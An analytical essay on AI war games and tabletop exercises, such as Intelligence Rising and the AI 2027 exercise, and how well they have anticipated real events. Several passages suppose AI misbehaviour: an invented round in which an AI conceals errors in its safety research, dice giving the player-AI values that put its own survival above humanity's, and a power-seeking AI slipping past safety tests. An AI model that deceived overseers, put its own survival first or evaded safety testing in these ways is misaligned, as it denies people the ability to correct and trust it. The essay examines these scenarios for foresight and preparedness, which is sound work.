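# Do war games about advanced AI anticipate what actually happens?

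## What an AI war game is, and what it would mean for it to be relevant

In a war game, the players' decisions shape a simulated conflict or competition. The modern form dates from the 1820s, when two Prussian officers, a father and son named von Reisswitz, wrote rules for representing battlefield manoeuvres. The chief of the Prussian general staff saw a demonstration in 1824 and introduced the game to the army. Businesses, emergency services and humanitarian organisations now play war games too. A tabletop exercise is a war game played through discussion, in which people take the parts of decision-makers and work through a fictional crisis as it unfolds.

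Since 2017, researchers have run tabletop exercises about artificial intelligence (AI). Players take the roles of presidents, company heads and sometimes the AI systems themselves. The games are usually set during the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people, or to superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better at it than the best people. The Center for the Geopolitics of AGI at RAND, an American policy research organisation, has run hundreds of these games with policymakers, company leaders and academics. Whether the games are worth the players' time depends partly on how well they anticipate real events, and "anticipate" can mean several things.

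### How a tabletop exercise runs

The organisers first choose a purpose, write an opening situation and assign roles. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, describe how they did this for some 30 early AI games. Before a game, the facilitator, who runs it and presents events to the players, either spent 15 to 30 minutes with each player or had the players read up on their roles alone. Players had to pursue their role's goals within real-world limits without being too conservative, so about one in ten of their actions was meant to be something they thought only 10% likely.

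Play then moves in rounds, each representing a period of time. These early games had four to eight rounds of one or two years each. A round began with negotiation. Players then took public and secret actions, so a company could publicly sign a safety agreement and secretly continue the research it banned. The facilitator worked out the results, told some of them only to the teams concerned, and opened the next round with an update on the state of the world.

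Working out the results is called adjudication. The facilitator can simply decide, or roll dice where the outcome is uncertain. Some games score each action against the resources behind it, and others use a separate team of umpires. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) recommends that adjudicators intervene as little as possible, because an adjudicator can easily become the "dominant player".

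That danger is worse in an AI game than in most military ones. Between 1942 and 1945, a Royal Navy unit gamed U-boat attacks on convoys using rules based on real tactics, communications and decision times. The games correctly suggested that the submarines were slipping in among the merchant ships rather than firing from outside the convoy. Nobody has comparable experience of a superintelligence on which to base the rules. A ruling on what one could do in six months is the facilitator's opinion, and Avin and colleagues concede that results in their free-form games depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model".

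In the debrief after the game, the facilitator reveals what was hidden, and the players judge how well they served their roles' goals, say what surprised them and dispute rulings they thought wrong. The organisers may then publish an after-action report, which gives their own account of the game and their conclusions from it.

Formats vary a good deal around this pattern. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which 10 to 16 people spend two hours as a single committee advising the US president. An expert briefs them on a crisis, they discuss it and recommend a response, and a second briefing brings later and usually worse news. They then look back at their first choices. The organisers write both briefings in advance, so there is little to adjudicate, and the format is a borderline case of a war game. The game that accompanies the AI Futures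 Project's *AI 2027*, a written scenario of very fast AI progress, is closer to the classic pattern. At a session advertised by the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, players had three to four hours, each half-hour turn covered one to three months, and the facilitator was called "Reality".

Purposes vary as well. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, summarise a classification of policy games by the game researcher Bartels, who distinguishes four types:

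- System exploration games draw out how experts think a problem works and how it may develop.
- Alternative conditions games change the circumstances and compare the decisions people make in them.
- Innovation games look for options nobody has considered.
- Evaluation games judge the players' actions against a standard.

An innovation game succeeds if it produces one good new idea, even if every event in it was far-fetched. Later events are more likely to undermine a system exploration game, because they may show that the experts' picture of the problem was wrong.

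### What a game is not

A written scenario's authors decide everything that happens in it, including what the president does, while a war game's designers lose that control as soon as the first player moves. Scenarios and games also inform each other. The AI Futures Project drew on war games, among other things, in writing *AI 2027*, then used the scenario as the starting point for more games.

A computer simulation runs a model forward, and an analyst can rerun it thousands of times with small changes. A war game is easy to set up but takes a lot of decision-makers' time, and no two runs are alike because people choose differently even from the same start. A simulation can be used inside a war game, for example to calculate the losses in a battle. The boundary between the two has recently become less clear. *Studies in Intelligence*, a CIA journal, published an account of the *Snow Globe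 Multi-Player AI System* (2025), a platform on which language models play in war games. Software players make games easy to repeat, but their choices are primarily evidence about language models, and are evidence about presidents only if someone shows that the two choose alike.

A probability forecast attaches a number to an event that people can later check, such as a 30% chance that a foreign government steals a leading American AI model by a given date. A war game doesn't produce such a number. The Ministry of Defence says a war game can show that something is plausible, but not that it is probable. Even if six games in ten end in war, war is not necessarily 60% likely, because all ten may share an opening situation, a set of rules and a type of player. People who want both a story and a number have to combine two methods. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* (Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen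 and Hickman) does this with scenario planning and crowdsourced forecasts.

### One invented round

Suppose a game opens in March 2028. According to the briefing sheet, a US company has an AI that does its researchers' work, research there runs five times faster than it did a year earlier, and the best Chinese company is six months behind. A government may try to steal the American model, and under the rules the attempt succeeds on a die roll of five or six.

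The facilitator tells the company head in a private note that an internal test has shown the AI concealing errors in its safety research. The company head tells the president in confidence and offers to pause for two months if the government makes her American rivals pause too. The president refuses, because China would catch up, and posts soldiers at the data centre. China's leader publicly proposes talks on limiting AI and secretly orders the theft of the model. The die shows five, and in the next update the facilitator announces that China has the model.

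| What happened in the round | Who or what settled it |
|---|---|
| AI does the researchers' work; fivefold speed; six-month lead | Designers |
| The AI conceals errors | Designers |
| A theft succeeds one time in three | Designers |
| The company head warns the president and offers a pause | Player |
| The president refuses and posts soldiers | Player |
| China's leader offers talks and orders a theft | Player |
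| This particular theft succeeds | The die, at the designers' odds |

Design inputs are whatever the designers fixed before play, and player outputs are whatever the players decided or brought about. If the designers wrote into the scenario that a company announces an AI that does its researchers' work in early 2028, and a real company then does so, the game will look prophetic, but the players had nothing to do with the prediction. The designers' forecast may have been excellent, but it would have been just as good if the organisers had cancelled the game. Only player outputs can count as findings of the game, because they are the only part that nobody had until people played.

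Players' choices and designers' rules are easy to confuse when organisers count outcomes. If they play this round 30 times, China's leader might order a theft in 24 games and succeed in eight. The 24 out of 30 is information about the people who played China's leader, while the eight out of 24 reflects the designers' rule that one theft in three succeeds. The effect of that rule is harder to see in longer games. A leader who tries in three successive rounds succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%. Organisers could then truthfully write in an after-action report that China usually obtains the model, even though that result comes from the odds the designers set.

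Real exercises have the same structure. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes an afternoon he spent playing the AI in an *AI 2027* game. The organisers had fixed the pace of AI progress in advance, and a dice roll gave his character values that put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. The players could therefore discover how Adler would act in the role and how the others would respond, but not whether the AI would have dangerous values, because the dice roll had already determined that.

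Even player outputs are limited evidence, because they show only what particular people did given a particular briefing. If the briefing is false, a sensible choice can be irrelevant. The format can also steer players. In RAND's exercises, fictional staffs present the committee with courses of action, and an observer learns less when players choose from a list than when they invent an option. Outputs also depend on how well players understand their roles. Avin and colleagues noticed that most players have some idea of what a US president cares about, but not of what the heads of technology companies or AI laboratories care about, even though those leaders' choices matter a great deal in an AI game.

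### Four senses of relevance

Later events can bear a game out in four senses, and a game may do well on one and badly on another.

1. Same events: what happened in the game happens in the world.
2. Same decisions: real actors, in a situation like the one in the game, choose as the players chose.
3. Same pressures: the events differ, but real actors face the dilemmas that the players faced.
4. Useful preparation: something people learned or built because of the game helps them, whatever happens.

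A match of events is the easiest to recognise and the hardest to achieve. In the invented round, it would mean that China actually steals the model. The credit the game deserves would then depend on the baseline, which is what an informed person would have predicted at the time without the game. Most informed people would already expect governments to spy on AI companies, so the game would deserve little credit for anticipating an attempted theft, and more for anticipating a public offer of talks as cover for it.

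Comparing players' decisions with real ones is a fairer test of role-play, because the players supply the decisions. But the situation they played may never occur. If no president ever hears a confidential warning while holding a six-month lead, there will be no real decision to compare with the refusal in the game.

The claim about pressures deserves the most suspicion, because competition discourages caution in most industries most of the time. If a real company found a serious fault in its model a week before launch, with a competitor close behind, its head would face the same choice as in the game between disclosing a problem and keeping a lead, even without the theft or the soldiers. It seems reasonable to say that the game captured something about that case. But the match is evidence of the game's relevance only if the organisers described the dilemma beforehand narrowly enough that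 some real cases would not fit.

A war game can lead to useful preparation even if later events don't resemble it. Smith and colleagues report that players facing a cyberattack of unknown origin looked for "no-regret" responses, meaning steps worth taking whoever was responsible, such as hardening the defences around critical infrastructure. If a government does that and the only attackers turn out to be ordinary criminals, the scenario was wrong but the work is still useful. Evidence for this kind of usefulness is harder to collect, because someone has to show that the preparation followed from the game, that people used it, and that they would have done worse without it.

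A game can fail to predict events because people used it to prepare for them. In 1905 Major General J. M. Grierson of the British Army spent five months gaming a war between Germany and France. By the Ministry of Defence's account, he correctly anticipated Germany's plan of attack and Britain's commitment to Belgium. The Admiralty had expected to ship the army across the Channel in seven days with 42 vessels. In the game only 22 were running by the tenth day, the crossing took 34 days, and France fell before British help could make a difference. In 1914 the British force arrived in time and Germany lost the opening campaign. The ministry attributes the difference to changes the British made to their mobilisation and shipping plans because of the game. Its account should be treated with some caution, because it also credits the game with helping to bring about the Entente Cordiale, which Britain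 and France had signed the year before. Even if the account is wrong about this game, a warning may stop being an accurate prediction once people act on it.

Preparation can also do harm. The Ministry of Defence warns that people may draw false lessons from a single run. An organisation that has rehearsed one crisis vividly may neglect others.

Organisers disagree about which of these senses they are aiming at. The AI Futures Project writes of its scenario that "our goal is predictive accuracy", and the organisers of the Montréal session promised players the most plausible future they could build. Avin and colleagues define role-play partly as a way to predict a possible future. Girven, however, introducing RAND's exercises, gives their goal as "not prediction but preparedness", and the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford, holds that war games do not predict what will happen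 but can explain why and how an outcome came about. Some advocates want both prediction and preparation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Midway to Milliseconds* (2026) praises earlier games for leaving few surprises in the war that followed and recommends new ones as training for leaders. Even organisers who disclaim prediction do not avoid it entirely, since they choose a crisis they judge likely enough, or bad enough, to be worth rehearsing.

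## Intelligence Rising: 43 games of an AI race, 2020 to 2024

Avin and colleagues ran free-form games from 2017 onwards. After a five-day workshop in Oxford in 2019, these became Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise with fixed rules. Its designers ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024 and changed the core rules very little in that time. Twenty-seven of the games took place before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so there has been time to compare them with what happened afterwards.

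### How a game runs

Players form four teams, usually of two or three people each: the US government, the Chinese government, an American technology company (Alphabet or Microsoft) and a Chinese one (Tencent or Baidu). Each turn covers two years. As in the free-form games, players negotiate, take public and secret actions, and then hear the facilitator's rulings. The fixed rules give each team two policy actions per turn and a limited research capacity to divide among projects. Players describe the policy actions in their own words. A government might propose a treaty or order a cyberattack, and a company might open a laboratory abroad. Each team commits to its choices without knowing what the others have chosen for that turn.

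With only two policy actions per turn, players can't address every issue. A US president who uses one on Taiwan and the other on the coming election has none left for AI safety until the next turn, two years later.

Research follows a technology tree, a diagram showing which advances depend on others. The tree in these games has two lanes, one for AI that uses language and models the world, and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex settings. The fourth and highest level leads to what the designers call radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Along the way, new AI products raise "concerns", such as mass unemployment, which lower a global stability score unless someone deals with them. The score starts at seven out of ten and can fall to two or three by the fourth turn.

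The facilitator also tracks each team's soft power (influence), hard power (military force), cyber power and budget, and uses them to decide whether an action works. There is a US election every second turn. The facilitator rolls a die to decide the result, taking into account factors such as unemployment and foreign interference.

Most games end when one or more teams deploy radically transformative AI, though a team can win earlier through an overwhelming lead in cyber power. Each deploying team rolls for the safety of its own system, and a single unsafe system causes a bad ending, so the risk rises with the number of teams that deploy. If each system had an 80% chance of being safe (an invented figure), the game would end well 80% of the time with one team deploying, 64% with two and 51% with three.

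A great deal still depends on the facilitator. In one online game, the players spent six game years negotiating an agreement to stop most research on more capable AI. Alphabet then broke the agreement, and because its player did not understand how secret actions worked, the breach was public. China attacked the company's headquarters, the United States responded with nuclear weapons, and a final dice roll gave China a safe system and control of the world. Gruetzemacher, who was facilitating, said afterwards that Alphabet could plausibly have kept the project secret and that dice should have decided whether it did. A different ruling might have prevented the war.

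### From 43 games to twelve storylines

Gruetzemacher and colleagues published their conclusions from these games in the journal *Futures* in February 2025. Three of the four authors, Gruetzemacher, Avin and Fox, had helped design the game and had facilitated all 43 sessions. They were meant to fill in a form on the main events after each session, but only 17 forms exist. The fourth author, Saeri, who had not facilitated, gave each of the others their own forms as a reminder and asked them to list separately the storylines, strategies and behaviours that kept recurring. He then led a session in which they sorted their answers into clusters. This procedure, called a structured elicitation, makes it harder for one person to dictate the list, but it cannot recover events that everyone has forgotten.

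The result is closer to the pooled memory of three experienced referees than to a count of outcomes. They mostly report that something happened "often" or "in quite a few games". They had also been sharing lessons with each other for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers.

The players were an unusual group too. They came mostly by word of mouth, and at least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to. All five conference games took place among effective altruists, whose movement has a strong interest in AI risk. Twenty-one games took place in the UK, seven in the United States and none in China. The clients listed include AI companies, insurers, universities and think tanks, but no governments. The player who ran China in the game above had asked for the role, expecting the others to be kind people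 who hoped for a happy ending and whom a ruthless state could outmanoeuvre.

These are the twelve storylines, with the rules that Gruetzemacher and colleagues connect to each.

| Recurring storyline | Related rules |
|---|---|
| 1. Espionage and cyberattacks are widespread | Cyber power; secret actions |
| 2. Several teams reach radically transformative AI on the final turn | Victory conditions; separate safety rolls |
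| 3. Companies race, and preach safety while neglecting it | Research capacity; safety rolls |
| 4. The runner-up attacks to stop the leader | Victory conditions; the tracked powers |
| 5. Blocs form along national lines | The choice of teams |
| 6. Taiwan often comes up but seldom decides the game | Hard power; computing power |
| 7. Cooperation is hard and mostly comes from the top | Optional check for secret defection |
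| 8. Government policy is slow and reactive | "Concerns"; global stability |
| 9. Elections disrupt American strategy | An election every second turn |
| 10. The US government and companies clash over autonomous weapons, then often strike a deal | Autonomous weapons on the technology tree |
| 11. Teams hoard researchers, data and computing power | Research capacity |
| 12. Disruptions to chip supply slow AI without stopping it | Actions that cut others' research capacity |

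The facilitators accept that international relations experts would have expected many of these. Perhaps the game's most impressive forecast, which isn't on the list, was its pace of AI progress. The designers made AI advance faster than their own median estimates because they wanted players to consider that progress might be quick, and the faster pace turned out to be more accurate. But that pace was an input to the game rather than a result of play, and the designers were lucky that it was accurate.

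### Theft of models and secrets: partly matched

Theft of research secrets or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, was among the most common events in the games. It mattered most near the end. One side often led in research while the other led in cyber power, and a successful theft could wipe out a lead built over the whole game. Some victims found out too late to respond.

The real race has had at least one well-documented theft. In March 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing confidential files about the company's AI computing systems while secretly working with Chinese companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026. His case looks more like the old-fashioned spying in the games, where China's team bribed employees of Western companies, than like the theft of a finished model. The world has not reached the stage at which a theft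 decides the race. If such a theft happened, the public might not hear of it for years.

Industrial espionage was predictable without a game. American prosecutors had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking US companies in 2014, and Avin and colleagues had listed espionage among the topics of their games before the first of these 43 took place. The rules also encouraged espionage by giving every team a cyber power score for attacks and letting teams act in secret. The claim that companies and governments leave security until too late is more interesting, but testing it would require knowing what they have lost.

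### Near-simultaneous finishes: untested

Several teams often reached radically transformative AI on the same final turn, so the game had many winners or, if one of their systems was unsafe, none. By December 2026, AI had not changed society on the scale of farming or the steam engine, so these endings cannot yet be compared with real events.

There is some evidence that the leading AI companies were close in 2026. When the Pentagon stopped using one company's models that year, in the dispute described below, it moved its classified work to competitors' models within months, which it could hardly have done if one company had been far ahead. But the race could still have a clear winner, especially if the leader uses its AI to speed up its research.

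A race with several leaders was less obvious in 2020 than most of the games' other storylines. In 2019 the designers had seen talented researchers gather at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and they built the game around the idea that talent attracts more talent. They later acknowledged that the rise of OpenAI and Anthropic had weakened the case for a single winner. Predicting several leaders would deserve real credit if the rules did not make ties so likely. A turn lasts two years, so two teams that finish 20 months apart can count as finishing together. Teams can use any breakthrough that another team publishes, and the facilitator can also introduce one as an independent discovery. A game with three-month turns might have produced far fewer ties.

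### Companies that race while professing safety: partly matched

When all research was public, the company teams almost always raced. They spent much of their time persuading both governments that AI safety was important, then assigned their own researchers to making AI more capable. They turned to safety at the last minute or tried to get governments to pay for it. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered teams that were about to deploy the option of waiting, but no team delayed radically transformative AI because of an imminent safety concern.

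This is probably the most valuable finding in the paper, because many of the players already worried about AI risk and still gambled on deployment. But they had nothing real to lose. Someone who has played for hours wants to see the ending, and the victory conditions reward a team that deploys. The same players did sometimes agree to pause at an earlier stage, with good results, although the facilitators thought this less realistic.

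Some real companies have behaved much as the players did. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". But in April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview model because of the model's hacking ability, a kind of restraint the company teams did not show at the end of a game. Holding back a dangerous product is easier than holding back the system that would win the race, though, so we still don't know whether a real company would show restraint at that point.

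Before the first game, OpenAI had already warned in its 2018 charter of a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions. The games added some evidence that people who know about this danger, and say so, may race anyway.

### Slow government policy: matched, with little credit to the players

Government teams mostly reacted to problems that AI products had already caused. Some were still working on disinformation and data rules while companies were automating jobs on a large scale or getting close to radically transformative AI. When a government did act early on safety, it sometimes shifted its attention to other goals in later turns.

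The American record fits this well. President Biden signed a broad executive order on AI in October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's release, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Similar reversals happened in the games, where a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually upset earlier policies and agreements. The European Union is a partial exception, since the European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, before the boom. But the proposal had no rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, and legislators had to add them during the negotiations.

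This was a safe prediction because lawmakers had already been slow to regulate cars and social media, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite as precedents. They also say they designed the game so that companies would race ahead and create problems for governments that didn't act first. A government gets only two policy actions every two years, so even clever players will struggle to act first. Gruetzemacher and colleagues further claim that slow policy makes the world less stable, but they base this on a score that falls because the game's rules lower it.

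### Autonomous weapons and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic: partly matched

Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without a human decision. In the games, the US government often asked an American company to develop them, because the company had more research capacity. The company's players then argued among themselves. Sometimes they refused, but in quite a few games they agreed in return for resources or favourable policy, and many did the work in secret.

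The closest real case is a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and was already working for the military. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that it had been the first leading AI company to deploy models on the US government's classified networks. Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. In January 2026, news reports described a conflict over these limits with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. A contract worth an estimated $200 million was at stake.

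By late February the Pentagon was insisting that AI companies accept "any lawful use" of their models. According to Amodei, officials threatened that if Anthropic kept its safeguards, they would remove the company from their systems, label it a "supply chain risk", and use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry, to force the safeguards' removal. He pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, because the label treated Claude as a danger to national security while using the Act treated it as essential. He refused the demand, and OpenAI hurried to sign its own agreement.

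The Pentagon then applied the label. Amodei (2026) confirmed in a second statement, *Where things stand with the Department of War*, that a letter had arrived on 4 March, and argued that the label affected only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. Croxton (2026) noted in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments.

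Anthropic went to two courts and got opposite rulings. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and ruled against them on 27 August. She found "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). Under her ruling, the Pentagon could still choose another supplier, but it could not order other agencies to cut ties with Anthropic or forbid military contractors to do unrelated business with it, as *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explained.

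The other case concerned a 2018 law on supply chains, under which companies can challenge an exclusion only in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of three judges upheld the exclusion of Claude on 25 September. They reasoned that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that a recent disagreement over whether the contract barred its use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that it would work when needed. They rejected the company's free-speech claim because, in their view, the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because it supported regulation. Judge Henderson dissented.

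By then the Pentagon had nearly finished replacing Claude. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 10 September that 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had left Anthropic. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) said the rest was due to follow by October, while the department introduced military versions of other leading models. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still open on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) said the full court would probably agree to it, citing three major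 cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive.

The players had anticipated the subject of the dispute and, in some games, the refusal. But the real dispute was partly about surveillance, and concerned the permitted uses of an existing model more than the development of a new weapon. The bigger difference is that the government in the games typically got its way by offering a refusing company something, while the Pentagon punished Anthropic and turned to its competitors.

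The line-up of teams may explain much of this. Alphabet was the only American company in the game, so a US government that wanted advanced AI had to make a deal with it. The real Pentagon could choose among OpenAI, Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, all of which it had already contracted for its own AI platform. Gruetzemacher and colleagues name the game's focus on big companies, at the expense of start-ups, as one of its limitations. Here, that focus probably made deals look more likely than they are. Still, the companies that made deals with the Pentagon outnumber the one that didn't, so the games were a reasonable guide to the industry as a whole.

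Autonomous weapons were on the technology tree, so the subject was certain to come up, but the rules did not dictate what the players did about it. Two details hold up rather well. In the games, American teams very rarely used the Defense Production Act against companies, and the real Pentagon threatened to use it but chose a procurement law instead. Also, when an American team tried to nationalise a company, the facilitator could require an extra test to represent the company's legal challenge. This second detail was a sensible design choice rather than something the players came up with.

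An informed person in 2020 would have expected the clash without playing the games. In 2018 Google's employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and the company decided not to renew its contract. Other suppliers continued the work. In 2026 the Pentagon removed Claude from systems including Maven's later version, run by the data company Palantir. Predicting a repeat of Maven would have come closer to what happened to Anthropic than predicting the usual deal from the games.

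The dispute also counts against the fifth storyline, that companies side with their own governments. American teams in the games spent their early turns trying to win over American companies, and no published storyline has anything like the US government treating a leading American AI developer as a security risk.

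## AI 2027 and its tabletop exercises

Intelligence Rising used two-year turns and few dates, so it is hard to tell whether real events came earlier or later than in its games. *AI 2027*, the scenario the AI Futures Project published on 3 April 2025, instead moves forward a few months at a time and gives figures for benchmark scores, revenue and computing power. The project has since graded many of those figures, and it also runs a tabletop exercise that follows the scenario's timetable.

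AI 2027 is a story about OpenBrain, an invented American AI company, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. AI agents are impressive but unreliable in 2025, and in 2026 they take over much of OpenBrain's programming. Early in 2027, OpenBrain builds a superhuman coder, an AI that can replace its best programmers, and China steals it. AI then speeds up AI research so much that superintelligence follows within the year. The story has two endings. In one, the leading actors slow down and people stay in control. In the other, they keep racing and a superintelligence kills everyone.

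### How the authors wrote it

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had worked on scenario planning at OpenAI. He and three colleagues, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and repeated the process. They say they had no particular ending in mind. They wrote the race ending first, then added the slowdown ending because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. More than 100 people gave feedback, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

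The scenario's front page lists about 25 tabletop exercises, while AI Futures Project's *About Us* page lists "more than a dozen", with hundreds of participants. Neither page links any part of the story to a particular game. In an online discussion, a reader suggested further strategies for the characters, and someone from the project replied that these were plausible but had never come up in its war games, perhaps because the players lacked imagination. So the games seem to have served partly as a check on which moves people would think of. The project could estimate revenue and computing power by extending trends, but it couldn't predict a president's decisions that way.

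Because the authors aimed for predictive accuracy, the title has caused some confusion. In April 2025 they thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, but they did not think AGI would probably arrive by then. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 48% thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative probability passes 50%. The authors' medians were also later than 2027. Lifland, at least, expected real events to run slower than the story, since his median for a superhuman coder was 2030, as he recalled in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

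### The exercise starts in April 2027

The AI Futures Project starts the game in the scenario's April 2027, when OpenBrain has a superhuman coder, China has stolen it, and research is accelerating on both sides. That is the last point in the story that the group considers "anywhere close to a robust prediction". They thought governments were unlikely to intervene in a major way before a company had automated research engineering, and that no company would soon have good enough security to keep China out. After that point, they expected governments to consider extreme moves.

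Eight to 14 people play for about four hours. At the session that Adler attended, one player was the US president, another was the president's chief of staff, and a third represented everyone who works on AI safety. Other games have had players for rival companies, China and Europe. Each 30-minute round covers a few months. Dice rolls determine the AI's values, the scenario sets the pace of AI progress, and the facilitator decides the rest. One former player, who remembered playing for more than six hours, wished the responses to players' creative strategies were more trustworthy, because the facilitator had time only for quick, improvised rulings.

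The game's scenario begins in April 2027, so events through December 2026 cannot test it. All the grades so far apply to the written forecast, as will some later ones.

| Later event | What it would test |
|---|---|
| A company builds a superhuman coder in spring 2027 | The written forecast |
| China steals that model | The written forecast |
| The AI puts its own survival ahead of human interests | The odds behind the dice |
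| The president takes control of the company, or leaves it alone | The game |
| One government proposes a pause and the other refuses | The game |
| A company slows down after a warning about its AI | The game |

The game's opening depends more on a situation than on a date, so if AI progress is slower than in the story, the test comes later, when a president really does face a company with such an AI. If nobody has stolen the model by then, the comparison is weaker, because the players chose knowing that China had it. A smaller lead would also weaken the comparison. AI 2027 puts OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but by early 2026 its authors put the real gap between the top American companies at no more than two months. A company with a two-month lead has much less room to pause than OpenBrain has, and the president has to deal with several companies at once.

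Events have already partly tested one of the organisers' assumptions about government intervention. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed that a government may act harshly against a leading AI company well before anyone has a superhuman coder. But that dispute was about military use of existing models, and the organisers were thinking of intervention in AI development itself.

The project also needs to publish more about what its players did before anyone can compare their decisions with real ones. After more than 30 runs, it reports that most games end in superintelligence, that governments are sometimes "asleep at the wheel", and that the AI is sometimes misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals people did not intend. Cyberattacks happen in every game, an invasion of Taiwan in some, and a third world war in a few. Almost any future would fit this summary. Its most definite claims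 are about cyberattacks, which most people would expect anyway, and superintelligence, which is largely a result of the fixed pace. A record of how often presidents took over the leading company, and in what circumstances, would be far easier to check.

### Plan A and Optimal China

A player who took part in two variants of the exercise described opposite results. The humans easily won the first game, which resembled Plan A, an international slowdown that the project proposed in a later scenario. The US government in that game was more worried about AI and more competent than the organisers expect the real one to be, and it led an agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible. In the other game, Optimal China, the AIs won easily. There the Chinese government was the worried and competent one, and it found both human extinction and American dominance through AI unacceptable, while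 the other players behaved roughly as the organisers expect real actors to behave.

The player's explanation is that the United States has much more bargaining power than China. It has more computing power and more influence abroad, and without a deal it will probably win the race, though with some risk of losing control of its AI. China therefore gains from almost any agreement that guarantees it a share of the future, but it has little to offer a United States that is ahead and unworried. In the game, China couldn't even win over economic partners such as Brazil, which were afraid to oppose Washington. Kokotajlo thought China could have pushed harder for a deal early on, though it had little time because the game began only about nine months before superintelligence.

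That explanation makes sense, but two games are very weak evidence for it. The designers moved the worry from Washington to Beijing, so both governments differed between the games. In Optimal China, the AI's player also drew the AI's goals from a range between aligned and misaligned, and an unlucky draw could have decided the game. Luck alone could also explain the contrast. If the humans had an even chance in every game, regardless of which government was worried, a human win followed by an AI win would still happen one time in four. With five games of each kind, the humans would win all five of the first kind and lose all five of the second less than once in a thousand tries.

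A single game can still produce useful ideas. In Optimal China, missile strikes destroyed data centres, which made Taiwan more important because its monthly chip production became a larger share of the world's computing power. The AI in the game wanted power but had some ethical limits. American companies' safety tests missed its desire for power because they mainly looked for flagrant misconduct, which this AI would have avoided anyway. People who design such tests can use that lesson whether or not China ever proposes a pause.

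### Measuring the pace

The written forecast has been tested far more. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, contains the AI Futures Project's first grades of its own forecast. For each quantitative prediction, it estimates a pace multiplier, where 1 means reality kept up with the scenario, 0.5 means it moved half as fast and 2 means it moved twice as fast. It estimates that overall progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted.

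SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI models fix problems in real software, shows how this works. The best score was 72% when the scenario came out, and the authors predicted 85% by mid-2025. The best model reached only 74.5%. In the simplest version of the calculation, the pace is the actual gain divided by the predicted gain:

(74.5 − 72) ÷ (85 − 72) = 2.5 ÷ 13 ≈ 0.19

Progress on this test was roughly a fifth as fast as predicted. When a predicted level is reached late, the pace can be calculated by dividing the predicted time by the actual time. In AI 2027, the leading company was worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after the scenario was published. OpenAI was worth that much by October, six months after publication, so the pace was about a third of that predicted. Revenue was higher than predicted. AI 2027 predicted that the leading company would be earning $18 billion a year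 by the end of 2025, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion.

Some results depend on which version of the prediction the grader uses. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the programming tasks a model can complete, counted in the time a person would need. A graph published for AI 2027 predicted how this figure would grow, but it contained an error. Actual progress was 0.66 times as fast as the graph predicted, but 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the forecasting model behind the scenario.

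The method of averaging matters about as much. Averaging the predictions within categories such as benchmarks, revenue and computing power, and then averaging the categories, gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging all the predictions directly gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, where growth was mostly on pace, so they raised the direct average.

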